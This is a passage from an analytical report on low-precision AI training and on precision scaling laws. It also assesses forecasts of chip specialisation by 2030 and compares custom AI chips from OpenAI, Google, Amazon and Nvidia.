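The NVFP4 and FP8 models' scores are close except in coding, where Nvidia suspects noise. NVFP4's loss was less than 1% higher than FP8's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% higher at the end. In a separate comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model, MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens than NVFP4 to reach the same loss, which would cancel much of MXFP4's speed advantage over FP8.

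In 2026 Nvidia used NVFP4 to train models for release. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model with 120 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one with 550 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use about a tenth of their parameters for each token. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, tested an improved method on two smaller models.

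| Model | Tokens | Extra loss from NVFP4 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | about 1.5% | FP8 |
| 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | BF16 |
| 30 billion, 3 billion used per token | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | BF16 |
| 550 billion, 55 billion used per token | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average | BF16 for 74 billion tokens |

The gap seems to shrink as models grow, but the last row comes from a weaker test. Nvidia did not train a second 550-billion-parameter model in BF16. It switched copies of the 4-bit model to BF16 at three points and measured how much the loss improved, so any lasting harm from the earlier 4-bit training would not show up.

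None of these models used 4 bits throughout. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of the 8-billion-parameter model into NVFP4, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. They also found that the ranking of methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so many short academic experiments may have picked the wrong method. Nemotron 3 Super had a less visible problem, with the gradients of 7% of its parameters exactly zero by the end of training. In a smaller test model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16.

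Running a trained model in 4 bits is easier than training one in 4 bits. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares 16-bit (BF16) and 4-bit (NVFP4) versions of a model on 13 measures. The 4-bit version did worse on seven, better on four and equally well on two, with an average loss of 0.15 points. Its largest drop was from 24.4 to 22.1, on a test of work in a computer terminal.

### Precision scaling laws

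Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits. They trained 465 small language models and found that rounding has about the same effect as removing parameters:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

N is the number of parameters, P the number of bits and γ a fitted constant. The cube is there because weights, activations and the key-value cache each cause a loss. Kumar and colleagues take the cost of training to be proportional to N × P × the number of tokens. The best precision for a given budget is then the one that gives the most effective parameters per bit. They put it at 7 to 8 bits for any budget, and calculated that below 4 bits a model would have to be more than four times as large to make up for the rounding. Setting γ to 3.9 roughly reproduces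 both results:

| Bits | Effective share of the parameters | Effective parameters for the same cost, relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 66% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 26% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1% | 0.2 |

They also found that rounding a finished model's numbers does more damage the more data the model was trained on. Past a certain point, training on more data makes the rounded model worse.

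An important weakness of the law is that Kumar and colleagues fitted it to integers, which are evenly spaced, while floating-point numbers are closer together near zero. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) shows for a simple statistical model that rounding errors of constant size reduce the effective number of parameters, while errors proportional to the number being rounded do not. Both kinds reduce the effective amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), based on 366 training runs, found that the integer law fits floating-point results poorly at low precision, and that the best precision is between 4 and 8 bits over a wide range of computing budgets.

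In Castro and colleagues' scaling law, rounding in the forward pass reduces the effective number of parameters, and rounding in the backward pass reduces the effective amount of data. A developer can make up for both with a larger model or more text, and the extra speed of FP4 offsets the added computation when the amount of text per parameter is large. They estimate that Llama 3 would have been a good candidate for FP4 training.

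Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, dispute that more training can always compensate for lower precision. A weight near the boundary between two rounded values can keep jumping between them, which causes an error that neither more data nor more parameters will remove. Their law adds a constant for this error, and its predictions for held-out models were more accurate than those of Castro and colleagues. As the compute budget grows, every other source of loss shrinks, and the constant eventually outweighs the speed gained from FP4. If FP4 is 3 times as fast as BF16 and FP8 is 1.8 times as fast, the law implies that FP8 is the better choice for the forward pass above about 10^20 FLOP and for both passes above about 5 × 10^22 FLOP.

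Nemotron 3 Ultra is far above that limit. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the model needed roughly 6 × 55 billion × 20 trillion = 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. By Kim and colleagues' law, Nvidia should have used 8 bits. Nvidia's small loss gap does not refute this, because nobody has trained an 8-bit version on the same budget. But the largest run behind the law used about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so the law's upper limit is an extrapolation by a factor of 250. Nvidia's experience is better evidence that 4-bit training works at scale, though it does not show that 4-bit training is the most efficient option.

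### How many halvings are left

Three halvings, from 32 bits to 4, made matrix arithmetic about eight times as fast. Only two more are possible, to 2 bits and to 1, and if each doubled the speed, they could add at most a factor of four. Kumar and colleagues note that real gains from halving are usually below two. Layers that stay in higher precision reduce the gains further. If 15% of the matrix arithmetic remains in BF16 and the rest runs at full speed, moving the rest from 8 to 4 bits makes the whole 1.6 times as fast, but moving it from 4 to 2 bits makes the whole only 1.4 times as fast. A 2-bit number also has at most four values, and no one has trained a large model with 2-bit weights, activations and gradients. Four bits is probably close to the minimum for training.

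Supporters of ternary and 1-bit models reply that weights can use far fewer bits. In a ternary model every weight is −1, 0 or 1, which takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Multiplying by such a weight means adding a number, subtracting it or skipping it, so the chip needs no multipliers for these operations. Microsoft researchers reported in 2024 that ternary models matched 16-bit ones at sizes from about 3 billion parameters up. Kumar and colleagues accept that architectural changes, which these models use, can close much of the gap their law predicts.

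But these models reduce only the weights to so few bits. The activations keep more bits, and training still multiplies in higher precision, so it gets no faster. Decode does get faster, because reading the weights takes most of the time. At 8 bits per weight, the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section generates at most 48 tokens per second for one user on an H100. At 2 bits the limit is 191, and at 1 bit it is 383.

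The law of Kumar and colleagues favours very short weights when memory is the only constraint. If only the weights are rounded, the effective number of parameters is N × (1 − e^(−P/γ)), without the cube. For a fixed number of bytes, this is largest at the lowest possible P, because the extra parameters more than make up for the coarser rounding. They tested nothing below 3 bits, but *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) applies a similar law, in which each additional bit adds less capacity than the one before, to models with very few bits per weight. An operator who serves one user at a time may therefore gain from shortening weights from 4 bits to 1, even though this is of little use in training. Using ternary weights to save arithmetic as well would require a different chip, since Blackwell's tensor cores have no floating-point format below 4 bits.

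## The forecast of fully specialised chips by 2030

Aschenbrenner's forecast treats shorter number formats as a one-time gain from specialisation. Forecasters before him had given specialised chips very different weights.

### Forecasts from 2018 to 2022

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as "AI and Compute", found that the computation in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year since 2012. OpenAI credited GPUs and TPUs with part of this growth, but attributed most of it to researchers paying to use more chips at once. It thought the trend could continue partly because start-ups were promising much higher FLOP/s per watt within one to two years, though these start-ups did not overtake Nvidia. In the longer run, OpenAI expected cost to limit the number of chips and physics to limit their efficiency.

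Saif Khan and Alexander Mann made a stronger case for specialisation in *AI Chips*, an April 2020 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They calculated that an AI chip a thousand times as efficient as a CPU offers the equivalent of 26 years of Moore's law. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so they assumed that CPU efficiency doubles every 2.6 years. They argued that CPUs had won because of their huge sales and fast improvement, and that growing demand for AI and the slowing of Moore's law had weakened both advantages. But CSET counted GPUs as AI chips, so much of the thousandfold gain was already available to anyone who bought a GPU in 2020, and the comparison does not imply that another factor of a thousand was still to come.

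Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that Cotra took the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and considered six hypotheses about how much. She combined these with forecasts of algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending. In her model, a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025, the price halves every 2.5 years, and progress levels off towards a ceiling of 10^24 operations per dollar. If the price kept halving at that rate, hardware would take 53 years to reach the ceiling. The model therefore doesn't include a burst of progress from specialisation or a slowdown around 2030.

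According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox used data from 2020 to 2025 to show that Cotra had underestimated the growth of effective compute, which is computation adjusted for better algorithms. Effective compute depends on hardware prices, spending and algorithms, so her underestimate does not show that her price assumption was wrong.

Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.5 years across all of them, and every 2.95 years for the fastest GPUs of their time. For the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used, it doubled every 2.07 years, but this estimate is based on only 26 GPUs and the true figure could be from 1.5 to 3.1 years. These results suggested that GPUs improved no faster than Moore's law, and far more slowly than the 25-fold improvement in five years described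 by "Huang's law".

The study measured 32-bit arithmetic (FP32). A co-author later wrote that this was the wrong measure for modern machine learning because it left out tensor cores and shorter number formats, and that effective computing power had probably grown faster than Moore's law. From the V100 in 2017 to the H100 in 2022, 32-bit speed on ordinary cores rose 4.2-fold, doubling every 2.4 years, while the top floating-point speed of the tensor cores rose 16-fold, doubling every 15 months. Neither figure is adjusted for the H100's higher price.

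### What Aschenbrenner wrote

Aschenbrenner published his forecast in June 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "AI hardware has been improving much more quickly than Moore's law" because engineers were specialising chips for AI. His examples were the move from CPUs to GPUs, the adaptation of chips to Transformers, and the shift from 64-bit and 32-bit numbers to the H100's 8-bit format. He predicted that "we'll likely have totally-specialized AI-specific chips" by the end of the decade, "without much further beyond-Moore's law gains possible". He did not define "totally-specialized" or quantify the past or remaining gains.

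The passage supports Aschenbrenner's argument about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, by which he means AI that can do essentially any job a person can do remotely. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs, so he argues that forecasters should spread their uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten) of compute instead of over years. He expects effective compute to grow by more than 10 OOMs this decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade from Moore's law at its best. He expects much slower growth after the early 2030s.

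Suppose AGI needs somewhere between 0 and 20 more OOMs, with every value equally likely. If developers add 10 OOMs in one decade and 2 in the next, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in the first decade and a 10% chance of arriving in the second. This is why he thinks AGI will come either soon or perhaps much later.

He expects all three sources of growth (spending, hardware and algorithms) to slow. Developers once thought a million dollars an outrageous price for training a model, but he expects computing clusters that cost $100 billion or $1 trillion by 2030. After that, spending could grow only about as fast as the economy, at roughly 2% a year. Hardware improvement would slow to the pace of Moore's law. He is least certain about algorithms, but expects them to improve more slowly because AI companies would already employ most of the available talent and would have found the easier improvements.

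Spending matters far more to this argument than specialised chips do. A rise in spending from $1 million to $100 billion adds five OOMs, while growth of 2% a year adds less than a tenth of an OOM per decade. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 27% of the growth in training compute came from better chips, 40% from more chips and 33% from longer training runs. If training compute grows by half an OOM a year, as Aschenbrenner says, better chips supply about 1.4 OOMs per decade, no more than he attributes to Moore's law. In the example above, an extra OOM from specialisation in the second decade would raise the chance of AGI in that decade only from 10% to 15%.

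### The premises of the hardware argument

The forecast combines four claims:

- Specialisation has produced large gains.
- Such gains are finite.
- Chip designers will have nearly used them up by 2030.
- After that, hardware will improve only at the pace of Moore's law.

Specialisation has clearly produced large gains, mainly from matrix units and shorter number formats. One objection is that much of the past improvement came from manufacturing. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) break down the 3.2-fold rise in 16-bit speed from the A100 to the H100. They attribute a factor of about 1.5 to denser transistors and 1.4 to a faster clock, which leaves about 1.5 for better design. But the H100 also introduced 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which doubled its peak speed again and raised the contribution of design to about three. The comparison also omits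 the biggest gains, which came earlier with the first TPU and the V100's tensor cores.

Neural networks keep changing, but the idea that these gains are finite depends on the task staying fixed. When a new architecture replaces an old one, engineers can start fitting chips to it. Model designers also change their networks to suit existing chips, as when they shrank the key-value cache.

Still, each known source of gain has a limit. Tensor cores have already removed most of the instruction overhead, and designers can halve number formats only twice more, from 4 bits to 1. If a new model architecture runs badly on existing chips, redesigning the chips for it mostly recovers lost speed. A model architecture that needs less arithmetic or memory traffic would bring a real gain, but Aschenbrenner would count that as algorithmic progress.

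It is much less certain that designers will have used up the gains by 2030. Although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are pessimistic about hardware overall, they see more room for improvement in chip design than in manufacturing. They calculate that the H100 has about 80,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, and they think this number could fall. Narrow-purpose chips that are expensive to design could also become profitable as the market grows, and AI tools may reduce their design costs.

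On the other hand, they point out that Nvidia has been refining matrix circuits for a long time, and argue that Google's TPU v4 was about as efficient as Nvidia's A100, which was made with a similar process. If two companies working separately reach similar efficiency, there may be few ideas left for improving it.

This argument overstates how far chip designs had converged by the early 2020s. The speeds that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list for the A100 and H100 match Nvidia's ratings for matrices in which half the weights are zero, which are twice the ratings for ordinary matrices. They describe TPU v4 as essentially half an A100, with about the same speed per transistor. But on ordinary matrices TPU v4 reaches 88% of the A100's peak speed, so by their reasoning it is nearly twice as efficient per transistor. That fits Google's measurements, in which TPU v4 did about 2.2 times as much work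 per watt. The same correction gives the H100 about 160,000 transistors per operation.

Timing is another difficulty, because chips take years to develop and companies will have to start work by 2027 or 2028 on any design they want to sell in 2030. Buyers may also decide that chips for one architecture or one model are too inflexible. The gains from such chips would then still be available in the 2030s, and could become attractive if model designs changed less often.

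"Moore's law" may be too optimistic a forecast of what comes afterwards. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying in 2022 that it had slowed to a doubling every five years, or 0.6 OOMs per decade, well below Aschenbrenner's 1 to 1.5. Huang had a commercial interest in this view, since Nvidia sells chip design, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that they picked their quotations. But manufacturers' plans also suggested a slowdown. TSMC, which makes nearly all advanced AI chips, raised transistor density by 74 to 88% in each of three earlier steps, but forecast increases of 30% and a little over 10% for the next two. The number of transistors per dollar also fell slightly between Nvidia's A100 and H100 systems, though strong demand may explain the higher price.

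Progress could also be faster than Moore's law for reasons other than specialisation. Engineers can put more memory in a chip's package or build faster links between chips, and competition can reduce the seller's profit margin. Lower margins are a one-time gain too, so they would only delay the slowdown. Aschenbrenner seems to use "Moore's law" loosely to mean slow background progress, and on that reading this part of his forecast does not depend on an exact rate.

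### Three readings of "totally-specialized"

The forecast can mean that dedicated AI chips will exist, that most AI computation will run on them, or that further specialisation will bring no significant gains, and different evidence is relevant to each claim.

| Reading | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated AI chips exist | Google's first TPU, in use since 2015 | Nothing; it is already true |
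| Most AI computation runs on dedicated chips | Such chips make up over half of the computing power in use | GPUs keep the majority, provided that they do not count as dedicated chips |
| No significant specialisation gain remains | New chips improve only as much as better transistors and memory allow, and narrower designs do no better than GPUs | A narrower chip made with the same process does several times as much work per watt or dollar on models that customers want |

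If the forecast only meant that dedicated AI chips would exist, it was nine years out of date when Aschenbrenner made it.

Whether most AI computation runs on dedicated chips depends on whether Nvidia's GPUs count as dedicated. On the five-step scale of specialisation, an H100 and a TPU are both programmable AI accelerators. By that standard, or by CSET's broader definition, dedicated chips already ran most AI computation before 2024. The question is open only if GPUs are excluded. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimated that Nvidia supplied about 60% of the AI computing power shipped in both 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUs made up most of the rest in 2023.

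The balance could still change before 2030. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs for Google, had shipped computing power equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter, twice as much as in the second. But a TPU majority would be weak evidence of how much more can be gained from specialisation, because TPUs and GPUs with tensor cores do matrix arithmetic in much the same way.

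Aschenbrenner's conclusion that progress will slow depends on the claim that no significant gain remains. To test that claim, researchers would have to compare chips with the same manufacturing process and number format, running the same model for the same number of users. They would also need the cost of buying and running the whole system, because peak FLOP/s can rise without making real work cheaper. A single narrower design that beat GPUs could refute the claim, but confirming it would take several years of such designs failing to do so.

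How much a remaining gain would matter can be expressed in years. If Moore's law doubles performance every two years, a gain of G is worth

2 × log₂ G years

of ordinary progress. A twofold gain is worth two years, a tenfold gain 6.6 years and a hundredfold gain 13 years. The gain also has to apply to enough of the work. If a chip is ten times as efficient but can run only half of a company's computation, the company's total cost falls by a factor of only 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or 1.8. A chip with one model built into it cannot train new models, so it would face this limit even if it worked very well.

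If chips for a single architecture or model are on sale by 2030, Aschenbrenner will therefore have been right that totally specialised chips would exist. But if they are also far more efficient than GPUs and still rare, a large efficiency gain will remain for the 2030s, which would cast doubt on the other half of his forecast.

### Rival forecasts

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their forecast for a contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Sanders had studied possible successors to the transistor for his doctorate and was working at OpenAI. They started from the increase in FLOP/s per dollar between the A100 and H100, which was about 27% a year. Over 15 years, that rate would multiply FLOP/s per dollar by about 38, and they expected a factor between 10 and 100.

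| Fall in the cost of computation by 2043, compared with an H100 in 2023 | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| About 10 times | 50% |
| About 100 times | 40% |
| About 1,000 times | 6% |
| 10,000 times or more | 2% |

They expected most of the improvement to come from chip design, which would contribute a factor of about 6.5 if it kept its recent pace. This estimate is probably too high. On ordinary matrices, speed per transistor did not rise at all from the V100 to the A100. They thought it had doubled because their figure for the A100 assumed that half the weights were zero, while their figure for the V100 did not. From the V100 to the H100, 16-bit operations per transistor per clock cycle rose by a factor of about 1.7 in six years. At that rate, design would contribute a factor of 3.6 in 15 years, not counting any gains from shorter number formats.

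They were more worried about energy than about the price of chips. Electricity makes up about a tenth of the lifetime cost of an A100. If chips became 100 times cheaper but used the same energy per operation, the total cost would fall only ninefold. More specialised designs could help because they reduce energy use as well as chip area.

Dean's forecast is part of AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Dean expected performance per unit of chip area to keep rising 1.35-fold a year, and the total area of AI chips produced to rise 1.65-fold a year. The world's stock of AI chips would then grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 18 million at the end of 2025 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the total had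 passed 15 million, so the early part of the forecast was roughly right.

Design contributes little to these numbers. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin GPU to be about 2.4 times as fast as the B200, with a factor of 1.7 from a better manufacturing process, 1.2 from a larger chip and 1.1 from everything else. Dean also expected AI companies to use AI to design their own chips in 2027, but this would raise average performance per area only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, mostly through chips specialised for inference.

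The inference chip that Dean sketches has a much larger advantage in memory. For $600,000 it offers 200 times the bandwidth of an H100, about six times as much per dollar as the Nvidia GPUs he projects for the same period. Part of that advantage would come from avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. The sketch is also hard to reconcile with the projected average, because the chip has 100 times the arithmetic speed of an H100 on 60 times the area, or 1.7 times as much per unit of area, so producing more of them would lower the average. A forecast based on arithmetic speed can easily miss gains in decode, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth.

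Converted to OOMs per decade, the forecasts are surprisingly close.

| Source | What improves | OOMs per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Operations per dollar | 1.2 |
| Epoch AI, measured for 2006–2021 | 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar | 1.2 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | FLOP/s per dollar | 0.7–1.3 |
| Dean, to 2027 | Performance per chip area | 1.3 |
| Aschenbrenner, after about 2030 | Hardware in general | 1–1.5 |

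The other forecasters expected AI hardware to improve throughout at about the rate that Aschenbrenner expects only after specialisation ends. Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in the leading systems rose 1.6-fold a year, or 2 orders of magnitude per decade, which is faster than Moore's law. But newer chips are also larger, more expensive and use more power, so buyers gain less per dollar. If Aschenbrenner is right that specialisation will end, improvement in price-performance could slow much less than his phrase "much more quickly than Moore's law" suggests.

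Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also differ from him about the cause. He expects specialisation to stop and manufacturing to keep improving, while they expect manufacturing improvements to slow and most of the remaining progress to come from design.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2026, projects that AI data centres will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Annual growth would slow from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because of a shortage of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The forecast measures capacity in watts, so it leaves out any improvement in the work a chip does per watt. If chips become this scarce, companies will have more reason to pay for more specialised designs, since they could not make up for inefficient chips by buying more.

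## Custom chips at the largest AI companies in 2025 and 2026

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design AI chips for their own data centres, and OpenAI joined them in June 2026. Unlike the chips of the start-ups Etched and Taalas, these can run new programs and new models, which puts them on the same step of the specialisation scale as the first TPU and the H100. But several of them do only part of an AI company's work, usually inference, and their designers accepted lower peak speeds to make them fit that work better.

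### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is an inference chip that OpenAI designed with Broadcom, which also helps Google build TPUs. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip would work with language models from any developer. OpenAI still needs chips from Nvidia and others to train its models (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026).

OpenAI's engineers presented the specifications in August at Hot Chips, a yearly conference on chip design. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reproduces their slide:

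- 13.4 petaFLOP/s (13,400 trillion FLOP/s) in the 4-bit format MXFP4
- 216 GB of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory
- a memory bandwidth of 15.4 trillion bytes per second
- a power limit of 700 watts

OpenAI's written announcements confirm only the power limit. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) attributes the 13.4 petaFLOP/s to a revised version of the chip that was still in the factory in August. OpenAI ran its benchmarks on the first version, which does about a fifth less work per watt. *Hot Chips 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the 8-bit speed at 3.4 petaFLOP/s, a quarter of the 4-bit speed.

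Nvidia's GB300, the Blackwell Ultra GPU in its rack systems, has a higher 4-bit peak than Jalapeño, at 15 petaFLOP/s. OpenAI argues that Jalapeño outperforms it because Jalapeño's arithmetic units spend less time waiting for data. On a GPU, any core can read any address in memory, but each request is delayed by passing through a complicated memory system that all the cores share. The GPU can hide this delay only if it has enough other threads to run, and it often has too few when generating text for a few users.

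Jalapeño has 64 slices of processor cores, each with a short path to its own slice of memory. Each memory slice holds about 3.4 GB and delivers about 240 GB per second. The software stores each part of the weights and the key-value cache in the memory slice next to the cores that will use it. To multiply by a weight matrix, each slice of cores multiplies by the part in its own memory, and the slices then combine their results over a network that does only this kind of work. A second, more flexible network carries all other traffic.

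The delays matter because each layer has so little time to run. Jalapeño generates up to 700 tokens per second for one user of DeepSeek R1. The model has 61 layers, so at that speed each layer has about 23 microseconds, and a fixed delay of 5 microseconds would take up more than a fifth of that.

Jalapeño's matrix units are systolic arrays, like those in a TPU, but they also handle small matrices efficiently. Shan and colleagues note that the large arrays in TPUs and Amazon's Trainium can waste capacity when a matrix does not fill them. Jalapeño's cores also have ordinary caches, whereas most AI chips rely on software to copy data into on-chip memory. The caches save the time software would spend coordinating the copying, but it is harder to predict whether the chip will fetch data early enough.

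OpenAI also chose to run prefill and decode on the same chips, whereas many operators use separate chips for each. Suppose an operator has 60 chips for prefill and 40 for decode, and the traffic changes so that it needs 40 for prefill and 60 for decode. The decode chips can then serve only two-thirds of the requests, and more than half of the prefill chips are idle. Separate groups also have to send the key-value cache across the network. Jalapeño instead switches off the circuits that a phase does not need.

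OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) compares the chip with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on InferenceX, a public benchmark from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Jalapeño's result comes first in the table.

| Model | Nvidia chip | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | Shortest time per request | Most tokens per second for one user |
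|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 / 44,960 | 1.03 s / 1.80 s | 1,459 / 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 / 11,781 | 1.65 s / 5.99 s | 700 / 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 / 11,862 | 1.56 s / 5.31 s | 694 / 182 |

OpenAI produced these numbers itself. Shan and colleagues, who work on InferenceX, watched some of the runs in OpenAI's laboratory but did not run the full set of tests. They say single requests of this length are easier to optimise for than the long, many-step conversations of AI agents.

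The first column divides throughput by each chip's rated power, which makes sense for a company whose data centres are short of electricity. Per chip, Jalapeño processed 17% fewer tokens than the GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and 23% fewer on Kimi K2.5. Its measured throughput per watt was 1.5 to 1.7 times the GB300's, about what the specifications predict. Its rated 4-bit speed per watt is 1.8 times the GB300's, or roughly 1.4 times for the version OpenAI tested. Jalapeño's newer manufacturing process accounts for some of the advantage per watt.

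The gain for a single user is better evidence for the design. Jalapeño has 1.9 times the GB300's memory bandwidth but generated tokens about four times as fast. The remaining factor of two may come from shorter delays, although it also depends on how many chips each system used. OpenAI also advertises 104 times the GB300's throughput on DeepSeek R1, but that comparison is at the GB300's highest speed per user, where the GB300 can serve few other users and Jalapeño still has spare capacity.

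### Google's separate chips for training and inference

Google used a single main design for training and inference through its seventh TPU generation, Ironwood, which peaks at about 4.6 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. In April 2026 it announced an eighth generation with two designs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives their specifications.

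| | TPU 8t (training) | TPU 8i (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit peak, petaFLOP/s | 12.6 | 10.1 |
| HBM | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth, trillions of bytes per second | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Most chips in one pod | 9,600 | 1,152 |
| Special circuits | SparseCores for embeddings | A unit for combining results across cores |

The 8t has the higher peak speed because arithmetic limits training, and the 8i has the higher bandwidth because memory limits decode. With 4-bit weights, the 8t must process about 480 tokens each time it reads the weights to reach its peak speed, and the 8i about 290. A training run easily exceeds both numbers, while an inference service that has to answer quickly may not reach either.

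The two workloads also need different networks. In dense training, chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, which suits the 8t's torus, a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges connect. In a mixture-of-experts model, a token may have to travel to an expert on any chip. On a torus of 8 by 8 by 16 chips, the longest route is 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. Google connected the 8i's chips in small groups with direct links between the groups, which cuts the longest route to seven steps. This network would be harder to extend to 9,600 chips.

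The larger on-chip memory is for the key-value cache. Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that this memory keeps a model's "active working set entirely on-chip", but this is only possible if many chips share the cache. For Llama 3 70B, one chip's 384 MB holds the cache for about 1,200 tokens, so a text of 128,000 tokens would need the on-chip memory of about 110 chips.

Google has not published a comparison of the 8t and the 8i on the same task, but their specifications limit how much some tasks can gain from having two separate designs. A task limited only by arithmetic speed would run at most 1.25 times as fast on the 8t as on the 8i, and a task limited only by HBM bandwidth would run at most 1.3 times as fast on the 8i as on the 8t. Tasks that depend on the network or on-chip memory could gain more. Vahdat stresses that both chips can run various workloads.

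Gupta and Mugazambi report that the 8t offers up to 2.7 times Ironwood's training performance per dollar. Peak speed also rose 2.7-fold, from 4.6 to 12.6 petaFLOP/s, but a factor of two came from using 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. At equal precision, the 8t is about 1.4 times as fast as Ironwood. Google later added two more versions, including an 8i Max with twice the 8i's arithmetic, on-chip memory and bandwidth. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists all four as "coming soon".

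### Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Huawei and Cerebras

Amazon's Trainium3 multiplies 4-bit and 8-bit numbers at the same speed, about 2.5 petaFLOP/s. Using 4-bit weights therefore saves memory and bandwidth but no arithmetic time, which is acceptable in decode but a disadvantage in prefill. Amazon relies heavily on one customer, Anthropic. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* estimates that Anthropic's deployments made up perhaps half of all Trainium2 chips, the generation before Trainium3.

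Microsoft designed its Maia 200 for inference. It connects the chips with standard Ethernet, the technology used in ordinary computer networks, instead of a special link like Nvidia's, so it can choose among suppliers of switches and cables. OpenAI also chose standard Ethernet for Jalapeño.

Meta built its early MTIA chips for the recommendation models that rank posts and advertisements. To save money and power, it used the kind of memory found in phones instead of HBM. The second-generation chip's memory bandwidth is only about 0.2 trillion bytes per second, far too little to decode large language models quickly. Meta's later designs for those models use HBM.

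Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was looking into building its own chip, reportedly for inference. It already rents large numbers of TPUs and Trainium chips. Its own chip would let it adapt models and hardware to each other, as Google and OpenAI do.

US export controls keep Huawei from using the most advanced factories, so it makes up for slower chips by building larger systems. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend chips optically, compared with 72 GPUs in an Nvidia rack, but it uses a lot of power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power, measured in rated FLOP/s.

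Cerebras still makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer. Its third version has 44 GB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 trillion bytes per second, over a thousand times Jalapeño's. This bandwidth makes it extremely fast at decoding for a single user, but a model with a trillion 4-bit weights would need 12 wafers to hold it. OpenAI uses Cerebras hardware as well as its own.

### Rubin and Groq

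Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which began to reach customers in the summer of 2026, can both train and run models. Its two large processor dies have a combined 4-bit peak of 35 petaFLOP/s on ordinary dense matrices. Introl's *The Custom Silicon Inflection Point* gives 50 petaFLOP/s, the figure Nvidia advertises for inference, which does not apply to such matrices.

Shan and colleagues consider Rubin a fairer comparison for Jalapeño than Blackwell, because Rubin and Jalapeño both use HBM4 and the same manufacturing process. Against Rubin, Jalapeño's 4-bit speed is no longer exceptional, at 19 trillion FLOP/s per watt compared with 15 to 19 trillion for Rubin, depending on Rubin's power setting. Jalapeño still has at least twice Rubin's memory bandwidth per watt.

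In their comparison, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin and almost the same number per dollar. Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published the Rubin results in July, and OpenAI supplied the Jalapeño results. Both systems were new, so their software will probably improve. Jalapeño's result per dollar is partly due to Broadcom's lower profit margin.

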